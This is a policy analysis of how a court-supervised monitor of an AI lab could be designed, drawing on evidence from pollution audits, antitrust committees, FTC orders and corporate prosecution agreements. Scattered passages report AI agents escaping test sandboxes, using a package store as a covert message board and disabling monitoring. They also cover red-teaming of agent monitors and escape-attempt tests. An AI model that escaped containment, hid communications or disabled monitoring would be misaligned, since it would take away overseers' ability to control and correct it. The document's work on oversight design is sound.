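The researchers changed several things at once, so they couldn't say for certain which mattered most. But auditors under the new system reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as they began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change helped on its own. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator reformed its audits on the basis of the study and required auditors to be assigned at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

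The arrangement for Meta's auditor only partly meets the standards of this experiment. The states have a say in who gets the job, but Meta pays. The states could have asked Meta for the auditor's fee in advance and paid the auditor themselves. Adding a randomly chosen second team to check the auditor's work would also cost little compared with a settlement worth billions.

The Gujarat system would be harder to apply to monitors of AI developers. Random assignment requires a pool of qualified firms, and few organizations can currently audit a frontier lab. Paying monitors for accuracy requires a right answer, such as the amount of soot in a chimney, but two honest experts could disagree about whether a sandbox is secure. Unannounced repeat checks would be much easier to adopt. A second team could pick a fifth of the sandboxes the monitor had approved and try to get an agent out of them.

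### Engineers as monitors at Microsoft and Google

Most corporate monitors are lawyers, often former prosecutors, and one who has spent a career on bribery cases may not know where to look in a software company. In 2002, a federal judge approved a judgment in the government's antitrust case against Microsoft that instead set up a technical committee of three software experts. Microsoft chose one member, the governments that had sued it chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee and gave it an office on its campus. The members could question employees and read the source code of Windows.

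This committee helped enforce a duty that lawyers could not have checked. Microsoft had to license the protocols that Windows used to communicate with Microsoft's servers, so that rivals could make their own servers work with Windows. The license was useless without accurate technical documents. The committee's engineers tested the documents and found a great many errors. In 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite them and accept a two-year extension of that part of the judgment. After further extensions, the judgment ended in May 2011.

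However, the judgment barred anyone from using the committee's findings as evidence in court and barred its members from testifying. Such a rule may make a company's staff more willing to talk, but it would work badly in an AI settlement. If OpenAI's monitor found a breach, California would have to prove it again from other evidence, and OpenAI would hold nearly all of that evidence.

Judge Amit Mehta set up a similar committee in the Google search case. He had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly, and in 2025 he ordered it to share some of its search data with rivals. The committee helps decide which rivals qualify and what security they need. Its members must be experts in some mix of fields such as software engineering, artificial intelligence and data security. They cannot have worked for Google in the six months before joining, and they cannot work for it for a year after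 leaving.

Microsoft's committee had stricter limits. Its members could not have worked for Microsoft or its competitors in the year before they served, or work for them for two years afterward. Either approach would be hard to apply in AI because most people who understand frontier models work for a frontier lab or hope to. A two-year ban would deter many of the best candidates. But a monitor who expects a job offer from OpenAI soon is hardly independent, so a ban of about a year seems like the minimum a government should accept.

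### Privacy assessments under FTC orders

The FTC's experience with Facebook shows the risk of a monitor relying on the company's word. Under an order that became final in 2012, Facebook had to hire an outside professional to assess its privacy program every two years for 20 years, and it hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. The firm reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data through an outside app.

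The lawyer Megan Gray explained in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) why such reports could be so reassuring. People often called them audits, but the FTC's orders required only assessments. An assessor could start from the company's own description of its privacy controls and accept management's statements as support. That assessor might confirm that Facebook had a policy on outside apps without checking what the apps did with the data.

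The FTC responded with stricter rules in its 2019 settlement, which gave it the power to approve or remove Facebook's assessor. The assessor had to gather and test evidence independently and could not rely mainly on what managers said. In 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program. Facebook's duties had grown in the meantime, so the earlier and later assessments are not strictly comparable, but the stricter rules led to findings of the kind of problems that the earlier reports had missed.

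The lesson also applies to AI developers, who publish long descriptions of their own safeguards. An assessor who had interviewed the staff behind OpenAI's July test would have recorded that their sandbox was closed and checked no further.

### What an AI monitor would need to see

A monitor would have to test a lab's internal test environments as well as read about them. The package store that agents in OpenAI's sandbox used as a message board might have looked harmless on a diagram. The monitor's own engineers should be able to put an agent, or a person acting as one, into a live test environment without warning and try to reach the internet from there.

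The monitor would also need a full list of training runs, because models can act on computers during training as well as during tests. A company could leave a run off the list by mistake or on purpose. Records of its computing use would help reveal the omission, since a large training run occupies many chips for weeks.

The incident logs have to be originals, not redacted copies like those Bonta says he received. OpenAI has had both accidental wipes and agents that disabled monitoring, so to preserve the logs it should copy them to a system that its agents cannot reach and its staff cannot edit.

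A monitor would need some way to examine unreleased models, because labs often use their most capable systems internally long before releasing them, if they release them at all. This includes the model that OpenAI locked away after the July attack, which the monitor could perhaps examine in a sealed room with an OpenAI engineer present.

Brundage and colleagues, whose audit levels could also support a safe harbor, cover much the same ground. They want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, records of computing use and internal decisions, and staff. How much of this an auditor gets would depend on which of the four levels the audit aims for:

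- At level 1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak only about a particular system. This is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI in general.
- At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and assess the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want this soon for the most advanced developers.
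- Levels 3 and 4 would leave progressively less to trust. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level was feasible in January 2026.

These levels would be useful in a settlement because "independent audit" is a vague term. A developer could meet a clause requiring one with a level 1 audit of a single product, which would reveal little about the developer's test environments. California should explicitly ask OpenAI for a level 2 audit and specify the access it includes.

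Labs reasonably worry that a monitor could leak their secrets or become a target for spies. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality terms. AI tools could summarize records that are too sensitive to share, but a monitor who relied on summaries from the company's own model would be trusting the thing under inspection. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and that standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. The Gujarat results strongly support their call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

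An audit of a lab also goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's conclusions to lapse when their assumptions stop being true, and they want new reviews after a major release or a serious incident, with automatic checks in between. This schedule is much better than Meta's five reports because the monitor would start work soon after an incident, such as an agent escaping.

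OpenAI has already given outside investigators access voluntarily. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside researchers found gaps in the company's internal agent monitoring when they had three weeks of deep access to it. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the Hugging Face attack, investigators planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. The company invited them back twice because of limitations in the data, according to a passage from the report quoted in a LessWrong comment.

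OpenAI deserves credit for the invitations, but it was free not to send them. A monitor under a settlement would have a right to return and could ask a judge to enforce it. The monitor would still depend to some extent on the company's honesty, since no auditor can yet rule out deception by a frontier lab. The settlement should therefore make it a breach to lie to the monitor or hide records, even if the lab's sandboxes turn out to be secure.

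## Whether monitors and prosecution agreements reduce later violations

Federal prosecutors have put monitors into dozens of large companies since 2001, so researchers can compare those companies' later violations with those of similar companies. The best study found roughly a fifth to a quarter fewer violations while the monitor was there and no clear difference afterwards. The evidence on prosecution agreements as a whole is more mixed. All of this evidence comes from companies like banks, drug makers and oil producers, and most of the violations are routine, so an attorney general can apply only part of it to an AI lab.

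### Companies with and without a monitor

Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023), in *Out of Site, Out of Mind*, studied 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that the Justice Department signed with publicly listed companies between 2001 and 2019. They compared the 59 agreements in which prosecutors required a monitor with the 134 that had none.

They counted each company's violations per year using the nonprofit Good Jobs First's database of penalties from 47 federal agencies. The companies had 8,820 violations between 2000 and 2019. The average per company was 46 and the median was 20, because a few companies had hundreds. The researchers dropped one company, Alpha Natural Resources, which had 3,840 violations.

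Gallo and colleagues then used a method called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, both groups average 4 violations a year before the agreements. During the agreements, the average rises to 4.4 at companies without monitors and falls to 3.3 at companies with them. The method takes 4.4 as what the monitored companies would have averaged without monitors, so the estimated effect of monitors is a 25% reduction. This works only if violations in the two groups would have followed the same trend without monitors. Gallo and colleagues found no significant difference in the groups' trends before the agreements, which supports that assumption but can't prove it.

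On this measure, companies with monitors had 18% to 25% fewer violations during the agreement than companies without them. After the monitors left, the difference was not statistically significant.

Gallo and colleagues calculate that the drop amounts to 8 to 12 fewer violations per company. That seems too high, because it applies the percentages to the 46 violations that an average company had over 20 years, while monitors stayed for only 31 months on average. At the 20-year rate, a company would have about six violations in 31 months, so a monitor would prevent one or two.

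About 37% of the violations broke employment laws and 25% broke environmental laws. But nearly half of the monitors were appointed because of foreign bribery, which accounts for only 2% of the violations. It isn't obvious why a lawyer who checks a company's payments to foreign officials would reduce its workplace fines. Perhaps a monitor makes managers more careful about everything, or something else at these companies changed at the same time. Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis without violations of the type that had led to each agreement, and the results barely changed. So the drop holds up for ordinary offenses, but the study provides less evidence about the problem each monitor was appointed to fix.

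### Why companies with monitors differ from the start

Prosecutors don't assign monitors at random. They were 18 to 22 percentage points less likely to require one if the company had reported its own wrongdoing, and also less likely if its board was more independent. They were more likely to require one if the company was paying a larger penalty. Agreements with a monitor also demanded more of companies in other ways: 78% required board changes, compared with 40% of agreements without one, and 97% required a new or better compliance program, compared with 75%.

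These differences could bias a simple comparison in either direction. If prosecutors send monitors to the worst companies, those companies might have done badly anyway, which would make monitors look less useful than they are. But the same companies also had to change their boards and compliance programs, and those reforms might make monitors look more useful than they are.

Gallo and colleagues tried three ways of making the groups more alike:

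- They sorted companies into bins by size, payment, board independence, self-reporting and required board changes, and compared companies within the same bin. Companies with monitors had 23% to 25% fewer violations.
- They gave more weight to the unmonitored companies that looked most like the monitored ones. The drop was 25% to 32%.
- They used software to compare the wording of the compliance terms, and matched companies whose agreements asked for similar things. The drop was 18% or 19%, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

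Accounting for the agreements' wording is the most demanding test because it comes closest to comparing two companies that made the same promises and differ only in whether a monitor checked their compliance. The effect barely holds under this test.

Matching cannot remove unrecorded differences between companies, such as a chief executive's private belief that the rules are silly. By one standard calculation, such differences would have to matter at least twice as much as all the measured ones to eliminate the effect. A change of administration also allows a useful comparison. Monitors were common under President Obama, and the first Trump administration then cut back on them, so two similar companies could get different treatment because they settled a few years apart. This comparison is weaker evidence than the random assignment in the Gujarat experiment on auditors. Prosecutors could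 get much better evidence by drawing lots in borderline cases, but none appears to have tried it.

### How sure the fading effect is

The paper's title suggests that companies return to their earlier behavior once the monitor leaves. That is the most likely reading of the results, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that violations initially fell.

In the simplest version of the analysis, the best estimate for the years after the monitor left is a drop of about 9%, with a margin of error that runs from a 26% drop to a 12% rise. The estimate for the monitor's time on site is a drop of about 23%, with a range of 6% to 37%. These ranges overlap a great deal, and this study would have trouble detecting a lasting improvement of, say, 15%.

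Another problem is that the database doesn't record when the misconduct took place, as Shirley (2023) points out in *Crime and Punishment*. Judging from other records, Shirley estimates that misconduct is punished two to four years after it ends, and so dates each violation two years before the case ended. Gallo and colleagues appear to have counted each case in the year it ended. If so, some of the penalties during a monitor's 31 months were for conduct before the monitor arrived, and some of the rise afterwards came from conduct during the monitorship. The gap is probably much shorter for routine employment and environmental fines, which make up most of the data. Still, the study can't show exactly when companies behaved better.

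Recorded violations might also have fallen because other regulators inspected less, trusting the monitor to keep watch. Gallo and colleagues checked EPA inspection records and found no significant decline. But among companies that the EPA inspects at all, they estimated that inspections fell about 23% while the monitor was there. That was almost the same as the drop in violations, and it only narrowly missed significance. Inspections stayed nearly as low after the monitors left, though, while violations went back up, so fewer inspections probably don't explain the whole pattern.

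Gallo and colleagues also measured how much executives talked about ethics and compliance in the unscripted question-and-answer part of their calls with investors. Such talk rose by 24% to 28% in companies with monitors. They conclude that this change faded too, but their estimates for the years after the monitor left are less precise and slightly higher than those for the years before. Talk is also an unreliable measure of ethics, since executives have a reason to mention compliance while a monitor is present.

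The change in how executives talked may have lasted longer where the monitor had done the job before or stayed longer, but the evidence for this is statistically weak. Neither experience nor length of stay had a significant effect on violations, though with only 59 monitors, about a quarter of whom had been monitors before, a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

Monitors are also expensive. Gallo and colleagues estimate that the average monitor costs a company $30 million to $50 million in total, and one reportedly cost $130 million. Companies also spent less on research, relative to their size, while they had a monitor. After the monitor left, the estimated value of their new patents fell by 56% compared with the other companies, though this result is only weakly significant. The researchers suspect that monitored companies become wary of risky projects, and that this may be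 one reason managers later lose interest in compliance.

A monitor's fees would matter little to an AI lab, but the lab would take the loss of research seriously. If a monitor made OpenAI more cautious about which experiments it ran, its lawyers would call that a drawback of the settlement, while some of the states suing it would say the settlement was meant to have that effect.

### Prosecution agreements compared with guilty pleas

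Most companies that sign a DPA or NPA never get a monitor, so it also matters whether the agreements reduce later violations without one. The natural comparison is with companies that pleaded guilty, which get a criminal record but usually receive fewer instructions about how to reform and less supervision afterwards.

Shirley collected 212 settlements between the Justice Department and American public companies from 2001 to 2018, of which 127 were deferred or non-prosecution agreements and 85 were guilty pleas. After signing one of these agreements, companies were 14 percentage points less likely in any given year to commit a crime that prosecutors later punished. Companies that pleaded guilty showed no such improvement. Companies with agreements also became less likely to face SEC action over their accounts.

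That is a point in favor of the agreements, with three reservations.

- The gap between agreements and pleas disappeared when Shirley looked only at financial crimes, where the sample included just 18 guilty pleas.
- Crimes take years to come to light. Shirley's records end two years after the latest settlements in the analysis, so some of the newer offenses wouldn't have surfaced yet. Prosecutors were also turning more to agreements over time, so this may flatter the companies that signed them.
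- The two groups are very different. Companies with agreements had average assets of about $75 billion, against $28 billion for those that pleaded guilty. Of the 43 foreign bribery cases, 38 ended in agreements, while 30 of the 34 environmental cases ended in pleas. To a large extent the study compares multinationals that paid bribes with manufacturers that polluted.

Shirley acknowledges that prosecutors don't publish their reasons for choosing one kind of settlement over another, so the study can show that agreements and better behavior are correlated but not that one causes the other.

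The results on regulatory violations are less favorable. Companies became 7 percentage points more likely to have a violation in a given year after signing an agreement, while the likelihood didn't change for companies that pleaded guilty. If the two kinds of settlement had the same effect, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence for the difference that Shirley's abstract presents. For financial crimes, the companies that pleaded guilty had the larger increase. The safest conclusion is that neither kind of settlement reduced routine violations.

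Shirley also tested whether a monitor made an agreement work better, and found no significant extra effect on later crimes. This result and that of Gallo and colleagues can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Shirley counted only new federal crimes, which are far rarer than fines, and only 36 of the agreements required a monitor. The test also averages over all the years after a settlement, which would hide most of the benefit if monitors help mainly while they are on site.

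### What the agreements do to the companies

Prosecutors defend deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements mainly by pointing to the collapse of Arthur Andersen. If that argument is right, companies that sign agreements should do better than companies that face prosecution.

*The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance* (De Franco, Small and Wahid, 2019), a preliminary paper, compared 109 companies that signed such agreements with 496 that the government prosecuted. Three years later, shareholders in the companies with agreements had earned 21.4 percentage points less, sales growth was 11.2 points lower, and growth in the number of employees was 11 points lower.

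These numbers measure business success rather than lawbreaking. They may even be a sign that some agreements worked, since a company that stops paying bribes will probably lose the contracts it used to win with them. Or the companies with agreements may have had worse problems to begin with. The comparison group is also much larger than Shirley's 85 guilty pleas, so the two papers presumably define prosecution differently. Even so, these results make it hard to believe that agreements reliably protect innocent employees.

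Convictions also seem to put companies out of business less often than prosecutors feared. Gabriel Markoff's 2013 study of public companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 found, according to Shirley, that none had gone out of business as a result. Prosecutors may have chosen to convict only companies that could survive it, which would weaken the finding. But it suggests that prosecutors can credibly threaten charges.

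*Forced Remediation* (Files, Martin and Sun, 2022) found, by Shirley's account, that monitors were linked to lower audit fees and more credible financial reports. If auditors charge a company less, they probably think its books are less likely to be wrong. That is useful evidence about a company that committed accounting fraud, but it has little bearing on whether a company has stopped polluting a river or whether an AI lab has sealed its sandbox.

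### Counts of repeat offenders

Critics of the agreements often argue that the same companies keep facing new criminal cases. In the best-known version of this argument, *Soft on Corporate Crime* (2019), the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen found 38 companies that had signed a DPA or NPA and later faced another federal criminal case. These companies had signed 78 of the 535 agreements reached since 1992. Prosecutors gave 24 of the 38 at least one more agreement.

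Public Citizen's list is embarrassing for the Justice Department and includes some of the largest banks in the world, but it has no comparison group, so it can't show that the agreements failed. The other 457 agreements presumably went to nearly as many companies, so about 8% of the companies that signed got into trouble again. The agreements cut repeat offending in half if 16% would have offended again after a guilty plea, but doubled it if only 4% would have.

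Company size also distorts the count. If prosecutors notice an average of one crime per 10,000 employees every 50 years, a company with 10,000 employees would usually go decades without a noticed crime. A company with 250,000 employees would average one every two years, even if its managers were just as honest. Of the 38 companies, 36 have been on Forbes' list of the 2,000 largest public companies.

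A company can also look like a repeat offender without having become worse. A later case may concern conduct from before the first agreement, and a company under supervision is more likely to get caught. Bristol-Myers Squibb, for example, was caught when its monitor came across unrelated antitrust violations. The list also has at least one questionable entry, Arthur Andersen, whose conviction was overturned.

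In Shirley's data, the result depends on the comparison. Most repeat offenders in the sample had settled with agreements, as Public Citizen would expect. But when Shirley compared each company's record before and after its settlement, agreements had better results on new crimes than guilty pleas.

Public Citizen's evidence on enforcement is stronger because it doesn't depend on a comparison. Of the 38 companies, 12 faced a new federal criminal case before their agreement expired, and another 9 did within 18 months of its end. Public Citizen found that the department had not held any of these 21 companies to account for an apparent breach, and had acted on one only seven times across all 535 agreements. Some of the 21 new cases may have involved old conduct that didn't breach the agreement, but probably not all of them did.

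For years the Justice Department didn't collect the data it needed to answer critics of its prosecution agreements. GAO reported in December 2009 that the department had no way of measuring whether the agreements helped to combat corporate crime, and recommended that it develop one. It suggested tracking whether companies carried out the terms, as a rough sign of whether they had reformed. A year later the department produced its first annual report, which gave the number of agreements and how many had ended successfully or unsuccessfully, and GAO closed its recommendation.

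This is a poor measure because the department itself decides whether a company has committed a breach and, by Public Citizen's count, has almost never objected. A company can also complete every required training course and break the law the following year. The department needed a record of later violations with a comparison group, which outside researchers eventually built.

| | Sample | Compared with | Outcome | Result | Main weakness |
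|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallo and colleagues | 59 agreements with a monitor | 134 agreements without one | Violations of all kinds | 18–25% fewer with the monitor there, no significant difference later | Prosecutors chose who got a monitor, and the dates of misconduct are uncertain |
| Shirley | 127 DPAs and NPAs | 85 guilty pleas | New crimes | 14 points less likely each year after an agreement, no change after a plea | The two groups committed very different crimes |
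| De Franco and colleagues | 109 companies with agreements | 496 prosecuted companies | Returns, sales and jobs | All lower after an agreement | Doesn't measure lawbreaking |
| Public Citizen | 535 agreements | Nothing | Later criminal cases | 38 companies offended again | No comparison group |

### Police consent decrees

The best-studied court-supervised settlements involve police departments. Since 1994 the Justice Department has been able to sue a city over a pattern of police misconduct, and many of these cases end in a consent decree with a monitor who reports to a judge. Li Sian Goh found in 2020 that decrees with court oversight were associated with about 29% fewer killings by police, while federal intervention without a court had little effect. Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer, also in 2020, found that federal investigations of police departments usually reduced crime, but that the five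 that followed a notorious killing were followed by almost 900 extra murders over two years, probably because officers stopped engaging with the public. These studies suggest that court oversight may help, but also that supervision can change behavior in unwanted ways. The findings transfer poorly to companies. A police department can't go bankrupt, sell its riskiest division or move to another state, and taxpayers pay for its reforms. Its decree may last a decade or more, against about three years for a typical deferred prosecution agreement. Researchers can also compare killings, complaints and crimes in cities with and without decrees.

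### What carries over to AI developers

The study by Gallo and colleagues would be hard to repeat with AI labs because there is very little data. Their database contains a violation only if an agency had a rule, caught someone breaking it and imposed a penalty. Agencies have done that for workplace accidents and chemical spills for decades, but not for sandboxes that fail to contain AI systems. If California won a penalty over the July attack, the attack would probably appear in the database as a single case, and the 80 or so other losses of control in Bonta's complaint wouldn't be included.

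Serious AI failures are also too rare for a moderate improvement to be detectable. Suppose a lab averages one serious escape a year, and a monitor cuts that by 25%, about as much as the best study found. Over a three-year settlement, the lab would have three or more escapes about 58% of the time without the monitor and 39% of the time with one. Three escapes would therefore not show whether the monitor had failed or the lab had been unlucky. Combining several labs would help only a little, because there are few frontier developers and they copy one another's safety practices.

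Minor incidents are more common, but they have no agreed definition, and closer monitoring finds more of them, so a good monitor would probably raise the count in the first year. If California judged OpenAI's progress by the number of incidents it reported, the company would do best by not looking for them.

Some of this evidence applies to AI labs. Several failures behind the July attack, such as the internet access that staff noticed in May, were ordinary lapses in following up, much like a factory ignoring a broken alarm. Managers who expect a monitor's visit have good reason to fix such lapses. It is much less clear that a monitor would help with a failure nobody at the lab had imagined, such as the agents' message board. None of the companies in these studies had staff who could devise new kinds of violation as quickly as AI agents can.

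The evidence that the effect fades is imprecise, but a state that gets three years of supervision still shouldn't assume that the lab will stay careful in the fourth. The tentative evidence on experience and length of stay also favors longer appointments, especially as the first monitor of a frontier lab will be new to the job.

California could avoid much of the counting problem by measuring something that happens often. The monitor's engineers could repeat their unannounced escape attempts hundreds of times and record how many the lab caught and how quickly. If the lab caught 120 out of 200 in the first three months and 190 out of 200 a year later, the improvement would be far too large to attribute to chance. These tests wouldn't prove that the lab was safe against an escape nobody had thought to try. But Bonta's office would know within a year whether the lab's monitoring was improving,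 which the Justice Department has never been able to establish for the companies it supervises.

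## What happens when a company breaks the agreement

Suppose a monitor tells Bonta's office in 2028 that a lab has reconnected its hacking tests to the internet after promising a judge it never would. The state's options at that point matter well before 2028, because the lab's managers will consider them when deciding whether to keep the promise.

### What makes a promise worth keeping

A company that cares only about money keeps a promise if breaking it would save no more than the punishment costs on average. In symbols, it complies when

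c ≤ p × S

where c is the money it saves by breaking the promise, S is the sanction, and p is the chance that someone detects the breach, proves it and acts on it.

Suppose safe sandboxes would cost a lab $200 million more than leaky ones over the life of a settlement, and the chance of being penalized for a breach, p, is 0.2. The sanction must then be at least $1 billion, since a one-in-five chance of losing $1 billion costs $200 million on average. A $500 million penalty would be too small, because the lab would expect to lose only $100 million by risking it. If a monitor that cost the lab $50 million raised p to 0.6, a sanction of about $333 million would be enough, which is $667 million less than without the monitor.

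That calculation slightly overstates what a monitor can do. Suppose the state has a 50% chance of detecting a breach, an 80% chance of proving one it has detected, and a 50% chance of acting on one it can prove. Then p is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. A perfect monitor would make detection and proof certain, but that would raise p only to 0.5. To reach 0.6, the state would also have to become more willing to act. That willingness is often the weakest of the three factors, as the Justice Department's record with the repeat offenders on Public Citizen's list suggests.

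The formula also leaves out customers and investors, who can punish a company without the state's help. But they react most strongly when they are the ones hurt. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), by Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly, found that companies caught polluting lost market value roughly equal to their legal penalties, which suggests that their customers hardly cared. An agent that breaks into a bystander's servers is more like pollution than like a faulty product, because the victim is not a customer.

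Managers' interests can differ a lot from the company's. A manager who earns a $2 million bonus for finishing a round of tests on time may have left by the time anyone finds the breach, and shareholders will pay the fine. Personal liability brings managers' interests closer to the company's. The Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) with Boeing requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify that the company has reported any evidence of fraud on regulators or airlines, and a knowingly false certificate is a federal crime.

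Competition can quickly change c, the cost of complying. A lab that leads its rivals by six months loses little if it stops testing for three weeks to repair a sandbox. If a rival is about to release a better model, the same three weeks might cost billions, while the penalty is still the amount the lawyers set two years earlier.

Many breaches also happen without anyone comparing c with p times S, as when an engineer opens an internet connection to save an afternoon's work. A large sanction still helps, because it gives the company's leaders a reason to check on their engineers, but a huge sanction for an honest mistake also encourages them to hide it.

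### Sanctions from mild to severe

A settlement can provide for several kinds of sanction, and most use more than one. Roughly in order of severity, they are:

- A cure period gives the company some time to fix a breach before anything worse happens. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Boeing, from 2021, allowed five business days to repudiate any public statement that contradicted the company's confession. That is reasonable for a careless remark. It is much less reasonable for a leaky sandbox, since closing the hole does not bring back an agent that has already left.
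- A stipulated penalty is a sum fixed in advance that the company owes for each defined breach. Pollution settlements often charge by the day, at a rate that rises the longer the breach lasts. The government does not have to prove any loss. California courts do refuse to enforce penalties in private settlement contracts that are out of proportion to the likely harm, so a state would do well to put the sums in a court order and explain how it chose them.
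- An extension keeps the company under supervision for longer. Prosecutors could add up to a year to Boeing's three. This costs the company little unless it has an expensive monitor or badly wants the charge to go away.
- Contempt brings daily fines until the company obeys the court's order. Large fines for past disobedience are harder to impose. In *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the Supreme Court threw out $52 million in contempt fines against a union because it had not had a jury trial.
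- Revived prosecution is the threat behind every DPA and NPA. Aibel Group, an oil services company, pleaded guilty to bribery in 2008 after admitting that it had not complied with its 2007 deferred prosecution agreement, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Do Deferred Prosecution Agreements Deter?*
- A limit on the business stops the company from doing something profitable, such as selling to the government or growing, until it has put things right.

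California law allows a penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction. If OpenAI broke such an order and a court counted 17,600 violations, one for each action in Hugging Face's logs, the maximum penalty would be about $106 million. The lab in the example saved $200 million, so a penalty of that size would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught.

### Boeing breaks its agreement and gets another

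Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Two of Boeing's technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about a flight-control system, and the FAA had set the training for airline pilots without knowing how the system worked. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to defer prosecution for three years. Boeing signed a confession and agreed to pay $2.5 billion. About $1.8 billion of that was compensation for airlines, which Boeing could reduce by whatever it had already paid them.

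The criminal fine was only $243.6 million, Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding full simulator training for pilots. The fine alone therefore set S equal to c, and a fine that size deters only a company that is certain to be caught. The agreement added $500 million for the victims' families, though Boeing might have owed them much of that in civil suits anyway.

Prosecutors also decided not to require an independent monitor. They reasoned that the misconduct was not widespread, that senior managers had not facilitated it, and that Boeing was already improving its controls. Instead, Boeing reported on its own progress at least every three months.

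On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the bolts that held it, and Boeing could not produce a record of the work. The agreement gave prosecutors six months after its term to declare a breach. They did so on 14 May in a letter to the judge, *United States v. The Boeing Company* (Department of Justice, 2024), and Boeing had 30 days to reply.

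Prosecutors found that Boeing had breached the agreement in a general way, by failing to build a compliance program that could prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. Boeing's safety assessments between 2021 and 2023 had warned that doing assembly steps out of order could lead to the delivery of planes unfit to fly, but senior executives prioritized moving planes through the factory over fixing this. The compliance office took no part in those assessments. A judge could hardly have punished such a vague failure as contempt, but the agreement let prosecutors decide at their sole discretion whether Boeing had breached it, which was a great advantage while they wanted to act.

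The Boeing case seemed for a while to show that the department had become stricter. In 2021 Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco had warned that prosecution agreements "are not a free pass", and NYU's *Keeping Deferred Corporate Charges Deferred* treated the Boeing notice as the latest result of that policy. In July 2024 the Department of Justice (2024) presented a deal under which Boeing would plead guilty and spend three years on probation with an independent monitor.

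Judge Reed O'Connor rejected Boeing's plea deal in December 2024. The Jamaica Gleaner (2025) reported his concern that diversity policies at Boeing and in the government could make race a factor in choosing the monitor. He also objected that Boeing could veto the government's choice. A new administration took office in January, and in May 2025 it signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing instead.

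Under the new agreement, Boeing did not plead guilty and had no probation or monitor. It had to hire a compliance consultant of its choice for two years. The agreement requires Boeing to spend about $1.1 billion, which includes a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the victims' families (about $1.3 million for each person killed), and $455 million for its own compliance, quality and safety programs, counting spending since July 2024. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a Fifth Circuit ruling on the case, describes the entire $1.1 billion as fines.

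With the earlier payment, the fines came to $487.2 million, the most the law allowed and exactly twice what Boeing saved. A company that considered only the fines would break the rules again if it thought its chance of punishment was below one half.

O'Connor wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that the agreement would not secure the accountability needed to keep the flying public safe. He called the government's worry about losing at trial "unserious", since it had Boeing's signed confession. But he dismissed the charge in November 2025 because a judge can refuse a prosecutor's request to drop a case only in extreme circumstances, such as bribery. He had rejected an earlier deal that included a flawed monitor, so Boeing ended up with no monitor.

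Boeing paid more than it would have if it had kept its promises, and it could still face trial. The appeals court held that prosecutors can refile the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement, which runs until at least May 2027. Even so, Boeing broke a deferred prosecution agreement and then received a non-prosecution agreement, which is normally more lenient, so other companies may expect similar treatment.

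### Facebook's five billion dollars

A 2012 FTC order banned Facebook from misleading users about their privacy. In July 2019 the agency accused the company of breaking that order for years, for example by letting apps collect data about their users' friends and by targeting ads with phone numbers that people had supplied for security. Facebook paid $5 billion, almost 20 times the largest privacy penalty any government had previously imposed.

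Facebook's fine was only about twelve weeks of its 2018 profit. The company's shares rose on the day in July 2019 when newspapers reported the figure, which suggests that investors had feared something worse, such as limits on how Facebook used data. The rise does not show that the fine did no harm, because investors had expected a large penalty and Facebook had already set aside $3 billion.

The commissioners approved the deal three to two. Rohit Chopra, who voted against it, complained that the FTC had not established how much Facebook gained from the violations, so it could not know whether the $5 billion penalty exceeded that gain. In terms of the formula, the agency had set S without estimating c. The majority replied that a court would probably have ordered much less. Both points seem right, which would make the penalty a good result for the FTC but possibly a poor deterrent.

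Detection was weak too. The FTC opened its investigation in March 2018, after newspapers reported on Cambridge Analytica. By then the order had been in force for more than five years, and Facebook's outside assessor had reported nothing alarming.

The settlement also gave Facebook a new release, which ended any claim that the company, its officers or its directors had violated the 2012 order before 12 June 2019, including violations that the FTC's complaint did not mention. A government that punishes a breach with another settlement has to negotiate the release again, this time with a company that has already broken one agreement.

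Under the 2019 terms, Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify every quarter that Meta is complying, and he could face civil or criminal penalties for a false certification. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking this order as well, which Meta disputes.

### The cap on Wells Fargo

To meet sales targets, employees of the US bank Wells Fargo opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may never have authorized. The bank paid $185 million in penalties in 2016. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises large US banks, went much further and barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017 until it fixed its risk management.

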